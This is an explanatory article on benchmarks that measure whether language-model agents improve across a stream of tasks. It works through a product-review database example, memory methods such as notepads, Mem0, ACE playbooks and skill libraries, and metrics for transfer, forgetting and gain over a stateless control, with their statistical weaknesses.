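# Lifelong learning benchmarks for language-model agents

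## What does a lifelong learning benchmark for agents test?

A lifelong learning benchmark tests whether an AI agent does better on later tasks because of its experience with earlier ones. The agent works through a series of related tasks and may keep a record of those it has done. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these benchmarks have appeared since 2024. Researchers often use "lifelong learning" and "continual learning" interchangeably.

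One such test, from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent a database of Amazon product reviews and 40 questions about it, one after another. The database's ten tables cover office products, electronics and musical instruments, and the agent gets no description of them. Column names are terse, such as `prc` for price and `ts` for time. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two groups are in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of categories. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, before it submits an answer. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

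Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent with no prior knowledge of the database has to discover that electronics is group `g2`, that its reviews are in a table called `g2_reviews`, and that a 1 in the column `vrf` marks a verified purchase. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this takes two or three exploratory queries, for a score of 0.87 or 0.80. An agent that learned these facts during the first seven questions needs one query and scores 0.93.

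After question 20 the database changes. Electronics gains a second price column, `prc_v2`, with new prices, and keeps the old one. Review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old date entries become blank. Part of what the agent learned in the first half is now wrong, and the agent has to notice this for itself. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift.

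### How this differs from ordinary tests

In most agent benchmarks, the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it observed. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call this the episodic contract in *Always-On Agents*. WebArena and AgentBench, two widely used benchmarks, can run many tasks in parallel and in no fixed order because no task depends on another. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *LifelongAgentBench* that this design cannot measure lifelong learning, where the order of the tasks affects what the agent knows at each point. Their benchmark runs its tasks one at a time.

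Asawa and colleagues include a task only if agents start well below the best possible score, the tasks share some structure that no model could know in advance, and early tasks give clues to that structure. The odd column names in the database provide such structure, since even a model that knows everything about SQL could not guess that electronics prices are in cents. They argue that running an ordinary benchmark in sequence would not be enough, because its items are diverse and independent by design and test abilities that a model already has from training. A strong enough model could therefore do well without carrying anything over from one item to the next.

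Memory tests also differ from lifelong learning benchmarks. LoCoMo, for instance, consists largely of questions about long earlier conversations, so an agent can pass by recalling facts on request. The database task instead measures how many queries the agent saves by already knowing what the verified-purchase column is called. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that memories should be judged by whether they improve later actions.

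### Weights, stored state and the update rule

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment through tools, over several steps, to complete a task. The model only reads and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, builds the text the model reads (its context), runs the actions the model chooses, and manages what the agent stores. In the database task, the harness passes the question to the model, sends the model's SQL to the database, and adds the result to the context.

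Persistent state is whatever the harness keeps from one task to the next, such as transcripts, notes, memories or skills. It includes a note that electronics prices are in cents, but not the database itself, which belongs to the environment. For agents in everyday use, Ding and colleagues also count permissions, stored credentials and open commitments, which few people would call memories. A task stream is an ordered sequence of tasks, like the 40 questions, that an agent works through while keeping its persistent state. To see what the state contributes, researchers also run a stateless control, in which the same agent does the same tasks with its state cleared before each one.

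Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional work assignments, put all forms of learning into one rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a given text, and s is the persistent state. The experience e records the agent's actions, the responses it received, and any reward or feedback. U is the procedure that turns these into new weights, a new state or both, and n counts the updates.

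For most of the agents in these benchmarks, the rule reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so the weights stay fixed and only the stored state changes. This holds for all 17 combinations of model and harness that Zhao and colleagues tested, and Asawa and colleagues left weight updates for later work. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that most agents run on frozen models because repeated weight updates are costly and complicated. A frozen model can still behave differently at question 30 than at question 1, because its output depends on its context and the harness has more to put there by then.

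### How an agent with fixed weights can forget

When a neural network learns one task and then another, it uses the same weights for both, so the adjustments that suit the second can ruin its performance on the first. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) traces this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Researchers have spent decades on remedies such as mixing old examples into the new training data.

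An agent with frozen weights keeps the abilities its model started with, so if it could write SQL at question 1, it still can at question 40. In that sense, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) correctly lists immunity to catastrophic forgetting among the advantages of learning through context. But everything the agent has learned about this database is in its stored state, and it can lose that information in several ways.

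The simplest way for an agent to lose a fact is for the fact to drop out of the record. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing memories can delete the exact identifier, date or handle that a later action needs, even while the summary still does well on overall recall. If a note says "the electronics reviews have a flag for verified purchases" but omits the flag's name, `vrf`, the agent has to search again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term functional forgetting for a memory that is still stored but that the agent no longer retrieves, because newer or merely similar entries rank above it in the search.

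An agent may fail to use even a fact it has seen and recorded, a problem that better storage would not fix. Asawa and colleagues describe an agent that worked through 20 clinical studies of a fictional disease and had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients each time. The data in study 15 lacked the variables needed to identify 28 of those groups, such as family history and cognitive scores, though earlier studies had included them. The agent decided that these groups belonged to another study's scheme, submitted the same three figures for all 28, and scored almost nothing.

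An agent's memories can also conflict. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) examines cases in which several stored items bear on the same decision but differ in date or authority. It defines plasticity as replacing old information when a valid change is lasting, and stability as keeping established information when the newer evidence is temporary or applies only in a special context. After the database migration, an agent needs plasticity to look up electronics prices in `prc_v2`, which has replaced `prc`. It needs more caution with office products, because their new column for verified purchases covers only 70% of the rows and an agent that relied on it alone would miscount.

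Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that adapting to new tasks made agents worse at old ones, whether the agents changed their workflows, skills, memories or weights. When agents changed their memories, the average loss was only 2.3%.

### Raw records: full-context learning and experience replay

In 2023, researchers built several agents that learn while the underlying language model stays frozen. Reflexion wrote down what had gone wrong in a failed attempt and read the note before trying again. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, saved working code as reusable skills. In *CLIN*, Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023) then built an agent with a lasting text memory of causes and effects, such as "opening the fridge is necessary to access apple juice". The agent revised this memory after every attempt and could carry it into new tasks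 and surroundings.

Current methods differ mostly in how much they condense experience before storing it. An agent that stores raw records can decide what matters when it reads them, but one that condenses them has to decide while writing, before it knows what the later questions will be. It cannot reliably recover details it left out.

In full-context learning, the harness keeps the whole history in the model's context without condensing it, including every question so far, every query, and every result and error message. The harness adds to this history continuously and deletes nothing, and there is no separate retrieval step because the model has all of it in view. At question 8, the name `vrf` is somewhere in that text if the agent has come across it. Papers often call this method naive in-context learning (ICL), and the highest-scoring system in *Continual Learning Bench* used it.

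Its weakness is that a model can take in only so much text, and once the history exceeds that limit, the harness has to cut or summarise it. Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses made by Anthropic and OpenAI, summarise long conversations automatically, and anything a summary omits is lost from the context. Performance can also fall well before the limit. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that it drops sharply depending on the length of the text and the position of the relevant passage. The migration adds a further difficulty because, by question 30, the context holds query results from both versions of the database, and nothing marks the old ones as out of date.

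In the version of experience replay that Zheng and colleagues tested, the harness saves the full record of each successful attempt and puts the most recent few into the context for the next task. This gives the agent worked solutions to similar problems and keeps the context shorter than a complete history would. The name comes from neural-network training, where replay means training again on stored examples.

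Suppose the harness replays the last four successes. At question 8, the agent might see its solutions to questions 4 to 7. If none of them used the electronics reviews, the examples won't include the name `vrf`, even if the agent used it at question 2. The harness doesn't store failures, so an agent that wasted ten queries on a misleading column has no record of the mistake. The problem is worse at question 21, the first after the migration, because all four examples come from the old database and show procedures that worked there. Replaying more attempts widens the coverage, but Zheng and colleagues found that irrelevant material and context length limits then reduce the benefit.

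### Notes, extracted facts and playbooks

With a self-written notepad, the model chooses what to keep. In Asawa and colleagues' version, the model revises structured notes at every turn, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next step. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long contexts, describes a similar tool that lets a model create, read, update and delete memory files and use them in later conversations. A good notepad for the database would need a few lines to record that electronics is `g2`, reviews are in `g2_reviews`, `vrf` is 1 for verified purchases, and only electronics prices are in cents.

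The whole notepad fits in the context, so it is easy to read, and nearly all the risk is in writing it. A model that leaves "for electronics only" out of a note will divide office prices by 100 and get wrong answers that look reasonable. If it tidies the notes at question 15 and deletes a line it has not needed lately, it cannot get that line back.

Mem0, a memory system for chatbots and agents, automates the note-taking. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, designed it for long conversations, in which a user might mention being vegetarian and ask about dinner weeks later. It works in two phases. Each time a new pair of messages arrives, a language model reads the pair together with a running summary of the conversation and the last ten messages, and extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. For each candidate fact the system then looks up the ten most similar memories in its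 store. It measures similarity by embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The language model compares the candidate with those ten and picks one of four operations:

- ADD, if the store has nothing equivalent
- UPDATE, if the new fact supplements an existing memory
- DELETE, if the new fact contradicts an existing memory
- NOOP, if the store needs no change

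Before each action, the system retrieves only the memories that best match the current situation. Asawa and colleagues retrieve ten per step.

A fact about the database has to pass through each of these stages. The extraction step may miss `vrf`, because a column name in a query looks less like a fact than "the user is vegetarian" does. The update step may handle a conflict incorrectly. When `prc_v2` first appears, the model could reasonably store it as an extra column and leave the memory about `prc` unchanged, so the agent would have two answers for where electronics prices are. Retrieval can fail if ten other memories about purchases match a question about "verified purchases" more closely than the one about `vrf` does. Chhikara and colleagues also describe a variant that stores facts as a graph of linked entities and marks outdated links as invalid instead of deleting them, so the system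 can still reason about what used to be true.

A playbook is a long document of advice that an agent keeps editing. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed ACE, a method for maintaining a playbook, after simpler methods failed. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and office applications, they ran a system that rewrote its entire memory at every step. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens (the word fragments models read) and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no memory. They call this context collapse. They also describe a similar but slower problem, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation favours short, general advice and drops details of the domain.

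ACE avoids the full rewrite by editing individual items in its playbook. Each item has an identifier and two counters for how often it has helped or misled. The language model plays three roles. As Generator, it attempts the task and flags which items were useful or misleading. As Reflector, it works out lessons from the attempt. As Curator, it turns those lessons into a small set of new or changed items. An ordinary program then merges these into the list without using a language model, leaving existing items intact unless an edit concerns them. Another step uses embeddings to find and remove duplicates, either after each edit or when the context is full.

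After question 8, such a playbook might gain an item saying that `vrf` in `g2_reviews` marks verified electronics purchases, and a later question that relied on it would raise its "helpful" count. But comparing embeddings could wrongly flag "electronics prices are in cents" and "office prices are in dollars" as duplicates, because they are close in wording and subject. The counters also reflect only past results, so the item about `prc` may have the best record in the playbook even on the day of the migration.

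### Skill libraries and weight updates

A skill library stores procedures, as written instructions or code, whereas the methods so far mostly store events or facts. *Memento-Skills* describes a cycle of read, act and write, in which the agent retrieves a skill that fits the task, carries it out through the frozen model, and uses the result to revise the library. An agent querying the database could save an SQL template that takes a product group and returns its number of verified purchases, then reuse it for similar questions with little further reasoning.

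A skill has the assumptions of its first use built in, which makes it both useful and brittle. A template that joins products to their attributes fails for electronics, which has no attributes table. One that adds up electronics prices through `prc` still runs after the migration but uses the old prices, with no error message. In principle a skill could include the conditions under which it is valid, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* finds that current systems often leave these out. Libraries of limited size also lose skills. Yu and colleagues studied one that discarded its least-used entries when full. As the tasks moved from geometry to number theory, new skills filled the library, and the agent used the geometry skills less and less until the library dropped them. A long run of questions about musical instruments could push out the electronics template in the same way.

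Weight updates are the only method that changes θ. The agent, or someone on its behalf, collects examples from past tasks and trains the model further on them. What the model learns takes up no space in the context and needs no retrieval. A model trained on the first 20 questions might write `vrf` as readily as a common SQL keyword.

Here catastrophic forgetting returns in its original form, and Yu and colleagues give a short derivation of how it happens. Suppose that the weights are at a point where the loss on old tasks (a measure of error) is as low as it can get nearby. Training on a new task moves the weights by a small step −ηg, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and η sets the size of the step. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the change in the old loss comes from its curvature, which a matrix H describes:

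change in old loss ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg

A training step does damage when it moves the weights in a direction where the loss on earlier tasks curves upward, but not where that loss is flat. The damage grows with the square of the step's size. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, therefore adds a penalty to training of ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)², where Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters to earlier tasks, so that the important weights move less. Yu and colleagues tried it on two small models learning medical subjects one after another. It raised final accuracy in every subject, but by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

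Correcting a fact is also harder in a trained model. An agent with a notepad can strike out the line about `prc`, but a trained model has no single place where the fact is stored, so removing it takes more training, with the same risk to everything else it learned. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) combines the two approaches. New facts go first into an external store, and the system periodically trains the model on the store's contents. This training makes the model forget some of what it knew, and the system keeps the external store partly to correct those losses. The design does not yet solve conflicts between older and newer facts, because the training step treats everything in the store alike. If training ran at question 30, the model would learn from the notes about `prc` and `prc_v2` as though both were current.

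## How are learning, transfer and forgetting measured?

An agent's score can rise over a task stream even if the agent has learned nothing. Suppose it averages 0.5 on the first ten database questions and 0.7 on the last ten. It may have needed fewer queries because it had learned the column names, or the last ten questions may be easier. Similarly, an agent that scores lower after the migration at question 21 may have forgotten nothing useful but faced harder tables.

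A high score alone doesn't show learning either, since the model may have been that good from the start. Asawa and colleagues had agents fix 19 bugs in two Python projects, with a maximum reward of 1 per bug. ACE, the playbook method, earned the highest total, 11.6, but it still earned 10.0 when its playbook was emptied before each bug. Mem0 earned slightly less, 11.1, but benefited more from its memories, since it earned only 8.1 without them.

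To separate learning from task difficulty and prior ability, researchers need a baseline for the score. Some retest the agent on the same task at several points in the stream, and others run a stateless control.

### The matrix of scores

Repeated testing comes from work on neural networks that learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, give each task its own test set, and each time the learner finishes a task they test it on all of them. The results fill a matrix in which R(i, j) is the score on task j after the learner has worked through tasks 1 to i. A separate list, b(j), holds the score on each task before any learning. With T tasks, they define three measures:

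- Average accuracy: ACC = (1/T) Σ R(T, j), summed over all tasks
- Backward transfer: BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over tasks 1 to T−1
- Forward transfer: FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(j−1, j) − b(j)], summed over tasks 2 to T

Backward transfer compares the final score on a task with the score right after learning it. Forward transfer compares the score on a task just before the learner reaches it with the initial score, b, on the same task. For a neural network, b is the accuracy with random weights. An agent has no blank starting point, so the natural substitute is its score with an empty persistent state.

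Imagine an agent that works through the electronics questions, then office products, then musical instruments, with invented scores as follows:

| Tested | Electronics | Office products | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| After electronics | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After office products | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| After musical instruments | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

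Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.85)/3 = 0.75. For forward transfer, the agent scored 0.45 on office products and 0.65 on musical instruments just before starting each one, up from 0.35 and 0.45, so the average gain is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. For backward transfer, electronics fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and office products rose from 0.75 to 0.80, so the average change is (−0.20 + 0.05)/2 = −0.075. This average understates the substantial loss on electronics, so the individual entries are worth reading too.

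Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat forgetting as large negative backward transfer and give it no separate formula. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting on a task as the learner's best earlier score on it minus its current score. In the example, the agent's best electronics score was 0.90, reached while it was working on office products, so its forgetting on electronics is 0.30, not 0.20. Its forgetting on office products is −0.05, and the average is 0.125. The paper also measures intransigence, the failure to learn something new, as a reference model's score on a task minus the learner's own. If a reference agent reached 0.90 on musical instruments, the agent in the example would have an intransigence of 0.05 there.

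All of these measures are differences between scores, so they reveal little about why a score changed. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that such a difference counts simple confusion as forgetting. For example, an agent might still have the note about `vrf` but use the half-filled verification column that the migration added for office products, and its score would fall just as if it had lost the note.

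### What a full matrix costs

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato could fill a matrix for 20 tasks with little compute because an image classifier answers each test item in a single pass. An agent may need many model calls, tool calls and responses from the environment to finish one item. If each of the 40 database questions counted as a task, a full matrix would take 1,600 test runs and up to 24,000 queries, while the stream itself takes 40 runs and at most 600 queries.

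Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled such matrices in a preliminary experiment for *PATH-Bench*, using four agents, 50 tasks, two task orders and three random seeds. Each matrix has 2,500 entries, which makes 60,000 test runs in total. They dropped the method for their main benchmark.

The tests also must not change the agent's state, or the agent learns from being tested. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which Mem0, in its default mode, kept writing memories while it answered 50 test questions. It differed slightly from the control even before it had seen any training material. A harness can avoid this by testing a copy of the state and then discarding the copy.

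The same survey proposes a cheaper design, in which researchers choose a few abilities and measure them before the agent acquires them, immediately afterwards, and again at planned intervals. They can then compute how much of an initial benefit survives:

retained gain = (advantage over the control later) / (advantage over the control immediately after learning)

If stored experience gives an agent an advantage of 0.20 at first and 0.05 after twenty more tasks, the agent has retained a quarter of that advantage. The ratio is not calculated for an agent that never had an advantage, so failure to learn is not mistaken for failure to retain. The survey recommends recording elapsed time separately from the number and similarity of the intervening tasks, because either time or those tasks could cause forgetting. For changes in the environment, it suggests measuring how long the agent takes to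 notice the change and recover, and whether unrelated abilities get worse.

### Gain over a stateless control

A stateless control needs no repeated testing. Asawa and colleagues define the gain on task t as the reward with persistent state minus the reward in the stateless run:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The difference in score between the two runs cancels out question difficulty and model strength, because an easy question is easy in both runs and a strong model does well in both. On question 8, an agent whose notes save it two queries scores 0.93 instead of 0.80, a gain of 0.13.

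Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks with different scales, and an agent that already does well has less room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the headroom, the distance between the stateless score and the best possible one:

normalized gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

If an agent averages 0.6 with its state and 0.5 without it, and the maximum is 0.9, its gain is 0.1, its headroom is 0.4, and its normalized gain is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A stronger agent that goes from 0.8 to 0.85 has half the raw gain but a normalized gain of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Richard Hake applied the same formula to physics courses in 1998.

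Normalized gain depends on where the researchers set the maximum. For the database task they set it at 1.0, which means answering every question correctly with no exploratory queries. No agent can reach that by learning, since it has to look at the database at least once. For a poker task, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows the opponent's strategy from the first hand. Scores of 100% are out of reach, and the same percentage represents different achievements on different tasks. Normalizing also magnifies chance differences when the stateless score is close to the maximum. If the stateless score is 0.88 and the maximum is 0.9, a chance difference of 0.01 becomes a normalized gain of 0.5.

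Asawa and colleagues also report a normalized reward, which uses GPT-5.4's stateless score as the baseline for every system instead of the system's own. If GPT-5.4 scored 0.7 without state on the task above, the first agent's normalized reward would be (0.6 − 0.7)/(0.9 − 0.7) = −0.5, although its normalized gain is 0.25. The negative value means that the agent, despite learning from experience, still scores below GPT-5.4 without state.

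### How reliable is the control?

Any error in the stateless score carries over into the gain. Asawa and colleagues average the stateful score over five runs but measure the stateless score only once for each system and task. They reason correctly that order cannot affect an agent that keeps nothing, but a language model can still answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Their task-by-task results give the same error margins for gain as for reward, so the margins for gain leave out the uncertainty in the stateless score.

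The poker results suggest that this uncertainty is large. Five of the systems use GPT-5.4 and should play similarly when their state is cleared, but their stateless averages range from 0.54 to 1.18 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Some of this spread may come from differences between the harnesses and the rest from luck, but one run per system is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

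*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) uses the same tasks but compares every method with one shared control for each model, averaged over five stateless runs. Mem0 with GPT-5.4 averages 0.61 big blinds per hand in both papers, but its gain is −0.14 against its own control and −0.50 against the shared one. Gain over a system's own control isolates the value of what the system has stored, while gain over a shared control also includes any effect its harness has on performance when memory is empty. The shared control is less noisy, but it subtracts the same number from every method's score for a given model and task, so it ranks the methods exactly as their plain scores do.

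Comparing gains between models can be misleading, because the model that gains more may still perform worse. With Huang and Ma's method, RIKA, which adds a note to the context only when enough evidence supports it, Gemini 3 Flash earned 0.95 big blinds per hand and MiniMax-M3 earned 0.62. Without any experience, Gemini had earned 1.64 and MiniMax had lost money, so their gains were −0.69 and +0.76 respectively. A reader who saw only the gains would choose MiniMax, the weaker player.

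### What a gain leaves open

A positive gain shows that carrying state over helped, without showing which part of the state did so. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that a stateful run may keep conversation history, tool settings and a memory store all at once. It recommends further controls that share the same model, tools and budgets:

- An agent with the full history in its context shows whether a memory system adds anything to having more text.
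- An agent with a fixed collection of documents shows whether it matters that the memory grows during the stream.
- An agent without memory but with the same amount of computation shows whether extra thinking explains the improvement.

*PAST-Bench*, a test of personal agents, found that agents with the same overall gain differed markedly in whether the evidence showed they had improved in the intended way.

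A gain near zero is also ambiguous, because the memory may be poor or the stream may contain nothing worth remembering. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared ordinary streams with streams built so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. Differences between memory designs were barely visible on the ordinary streams but clearer on the constructed ones.

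Huang and Ma go down to the level of single memories. They freeze an agent's store partway through a stream, split it into individual claims, and remove one claim at a time. The contribution of claim a is

Δ(a) = average of [score with the whole store − score with the store minus a]

over the later tasks on which the agent would have seen that claim. They repeat each comparison five times and call a claim harmful if the 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) lies entirely below zero. Across four systems and three task streams, between 12% and 33% of the claims met this test. If the intervals are accurate, chance alone would flag about 2.5% of claims that have no effect, so most of these are probably real. The method can also miss harm. If two notes both give the old price column, removing either one changes nothing, and both look harmless.

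### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues include some streams in their benchmark that change partway through, as the database does after question 20. They call each stretch between changes a variant. They call the gain on the first task of each variant stability, because right after a change the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. They call the gain on the other tasks plasticity, because by then the agent has had feedback from the new variant.

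Let f be the share of tasks that come first in a variant. Then

stability = f × (mean gain on first tasks) / headroom

plasticity = (1 − f) × (mean gain on later tasks) / headroom

where headroom is again the maximum reward minus the mean stateless reward over the whole stream. The weights f and 1 − f turn the two group averages back into the overall average, so the parts add up to the normalized gain. Either can be negative. An agent that misapplies old knowledge after each change and then recovers has negative stability and positive plasticity.

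For example, a stream of ten tasks might change after the fifth and have a mean stateless score of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9. Tasks 1 and 6 come first in their variants, so f = 0.2. Suppose the gain is 0 on task 1, where the agent has nothing stored, 0.2 on task 6, and 0.1 on each of the other eight. The mean gain is then 0.1 and the normalized gain is 0.25, as before. Stability is 0.2 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.05, and plasticity is 0.8 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.20.

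Plasticity comes out four times as large, although the agent's experience helped it twice as much at the change as on any later task. This is because there are four times as many later tasks as first tasks, and the first tasks include the opening task of the whole run, where the agent can gain only by chance. The two numbers measure how much each group of tasks contributed to the total, not whether the agent is better at keeping knowledge or acquiring it.

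The groups are even less equal in the database stream. Only questions 1 and 21 come first in a variant, so stability there depends on a single informative position out of 40. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the questions within each half between runs, so at least different questions appear in that position.

The labels "plasticity" and "stability" are also imprecise. If an agent answers question 30 using a fact it learned at question 3, the benefit counts as plasticity, even though the agent is using old knowledge. Because questions never repeat, an agent could also forget everything it no longer needs without lowering its measured stability.

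### Repeated probes

Yang and colleagues also use repeated testing, but they record only one column of the matrix. In each sequence, the agent repeats a single probe task among other tasks. The harness stores nothing from the probe, so any change in the probe score reflects the other tasks or chance.

The first probe comes before any experience and gives a cold score, p(cold). The agent then does five warm-up tasks chosen to help with the probe, and the second probe gives a warm score, p(warm). The remaining probes, p₃ to pₙ, come at intervals through the rest of the sequence. Average performance is the mean score on everything the agent does, probes included. The other measures use only the probes, and each is an average over p₃ to pₙ:

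- Forward transfer: FWT = average of pᵢ − p(cold)
- Backward transfer: BWT = average of max(0, pᵢ − p(warm))
- Forgetting: FGT = average of max(0, p(warm) − pᵢ)

Suppose the cold score is 0.4, the warm score is 0.6, and four later probes score 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The four probes average 0.55, so forward transfer is 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. One probe is 0.2 above the warm score, so backward transfer is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Two probes are each 0.2 below the warm score, so forgetting is 0.4/4 = 0.10.

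Backward transfer counts only the rises and forgetting only the falls. For any number x, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, so subtracting one from the other restores the plain average:

BWT − FGT = average of pᵢ − p(warm)

In the example, 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, which is the fall from 0.60 to 0.55. Forward transfer includes this later change because it equals the warm-up improvement plus the change, which gives 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

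On coding tasks with mostly unhelpful histories, a retrieval system called HippoRAG-v2 had the highest forward transfer, at 7.0 percentage points. Its backward transfer was 6.0 points and its forgetting was 16.2, a net loss of 10.2 points after the warm-up. The five warm-up tasks must therefore have raised its score by about 17 points, and the forward transfer Yang and colleagues report is the part of that gain that remained after the loss.

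### How chance can look like forgetting

Because these averages are one-sided, random variation increases both of them. For example, an agent whose memory has no effect might solve a certain probe half the time. If it succeeds on the second probe by chance, its later failures count as forgetting, and if it fails, its later successes count as backward transfer.

The size of the effect depends on whether Yang and colleagues average their five runs of each sequence before or after taking the maximum. They define probe performance as an expected value but do not say which order they use. If they apply the formulas to each run separately, every score in this example is 0 or 1. A success on the second probe followed by a failure has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so does the reverse. On average, the agent would show 25 points of forgetting and 25 points of backward transfer with no change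 in its ability.

Averaging the five runs first makes the scores less erratic, since each is then a multiple of 0.2 from 0 to 1. The expected value of each measure falls only to about 12 points. For a probe that the agent solves 90% of the time, the expected value is 9 points without averaging and 6.5 with it. On the coding tasks, Yang and colleagues report 3 to 10 points for backward transfer and 5 to 18 for forgetting, so chance could account for a good part of these values. The exact share depends on how many of the probes have uncertain outcomes, because a probe that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the value expected by chance.

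More sequences would not remove this error, because the average would only move closer to the inflated value. More runs of each probe would help if researchers average them before taking the maximum. The difference BWT − FGT does not have this bias, because the chance contributions cancel, and neither does forward transfer. Researchers could also freeze the agent's memory after the warm-up and repeat the probe without further learning. Any "forgetting" in that run would be noise, which they could subtract from the measured forgetting.

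Chaudhry and colleagues' measure has a related weakness, since the best of several earlier scores is likely to be inflated by luck. If researchers test the agent that always has a 50% chance of success at three earlier points, with five runs each, the best of the three scores will average about 0.68. The agent will then appear to have forgotten about 0.18, even though its ability hasn't changed. This error grows as researchers test more often.

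### Counting the cost

Writing, maintaining and reading memories all take computation, so an agent can learn and still not be worth what it costs to run. The database reward counts the agent's queries but not the text it reads before making them, so an agent that saves two queries by rereading a very long history receives full credit. Asawa and colleagues report the cost of each system separately. A full run with ACE cost $62.8, while full-context learning with the same model cost $18.4 and had more than twice the normalized gain.

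Tokens per solved task combines token use and success. Suppose an agent without memory solves 20 of 40 tasks with 2 million tokens, or 100,000 per solved task, and with memory solves 25 with 3 million, or 120,000 per solved task. The agent has learned, but it uses more tokens per solved task, and the five additional tasks took 200,000 tokens each. The count has to include the tokens used to write memories, which are easy to overlook when the writing happens between tasks.

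Whether that spending pays off depends on how often the agent reuses what it stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the average cost over N uses as

cost per use = (cost of building + cost of maintenance) / N + cost of each query

If a playbook takes 50,000 tokens to write, needs no maintenance and saves 2,000 tokens per task, it breaks even after 25 tasks. If a migration made it obsolete after 20 tasks, it would have used 10,000 more tokens than it saved. Token counts and response times can also move in opposite directions. In one of the survey's experiments, summarising the retrieved memories before each answer cut the memory text from 226 tokens to 44 but increased the median response time from 0.15 to 0.37 seconds.

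| Measure | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | How well the agent performs overall | Whether experience contributed |
| Rise or fall over the stream | Learning, if all tasks are equally hard | Learning, if difficulty varies |
| Matrix: forward and backward transfer | Effects of earlier tasks on later ones, and the reverse | The cause of a change; losses on one task that gains on another offset |
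| Best earlier score minus current score | Loss of an ability gained at any point | Whether the best score was luck |
| Retained gain | How much of an initial benefit survives | Anything, if there was no initial benefit |
| Gain over a stateless control | Whether stored experience helps or harms | Which part of the state is responsible; forgetting of tasks that never return |
| Normalized gain | The share of available improvement achieved | Small effects, when headroom is small and scores are noisy |
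| Stability and plasticity shares | Where in the stream the gain arose | How well the agent retains old knowledge it no longer needs |
| Probe: forward transfer | Net change on one task since the start | Whether the change came from the warm-up or later tasks |
| Probe: backward transfer and forgetting, separately | Rises and falls around the warm score | Real change as distinct from chance |
| Removing one memory at a time | Single memories that help or harm | Harm that several similar memories share |
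| Tokens per solved task | Whether better results cost more | Whether a cheaper agent has learned or just attempts less |
| Cost per use over N uses | When the cost of building a memory pays off | Whether the memory will stay valid that long |

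## What did the first benchmarks find?

The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments still suggest something about how agents improve. A model that does better with records of past tasks in its context may have learned something about the tasks, or only what an acceptable answer looks like.

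### Learning from right and wrong answers

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) tested learning from a sequence of inputs and feedback. The model answers one item at a time and is then told only whether its answer was right. Before the next item, the system around the model can update the prompt, the memory or the model's weights. Wu and colleagues chose this feedback because it is easy to collect, for example through the thumbs-up buttons in chatbots. The final score is the accuracy over the whole sequence, so a mistake on the first item lowers it as much as a mistake on the last.

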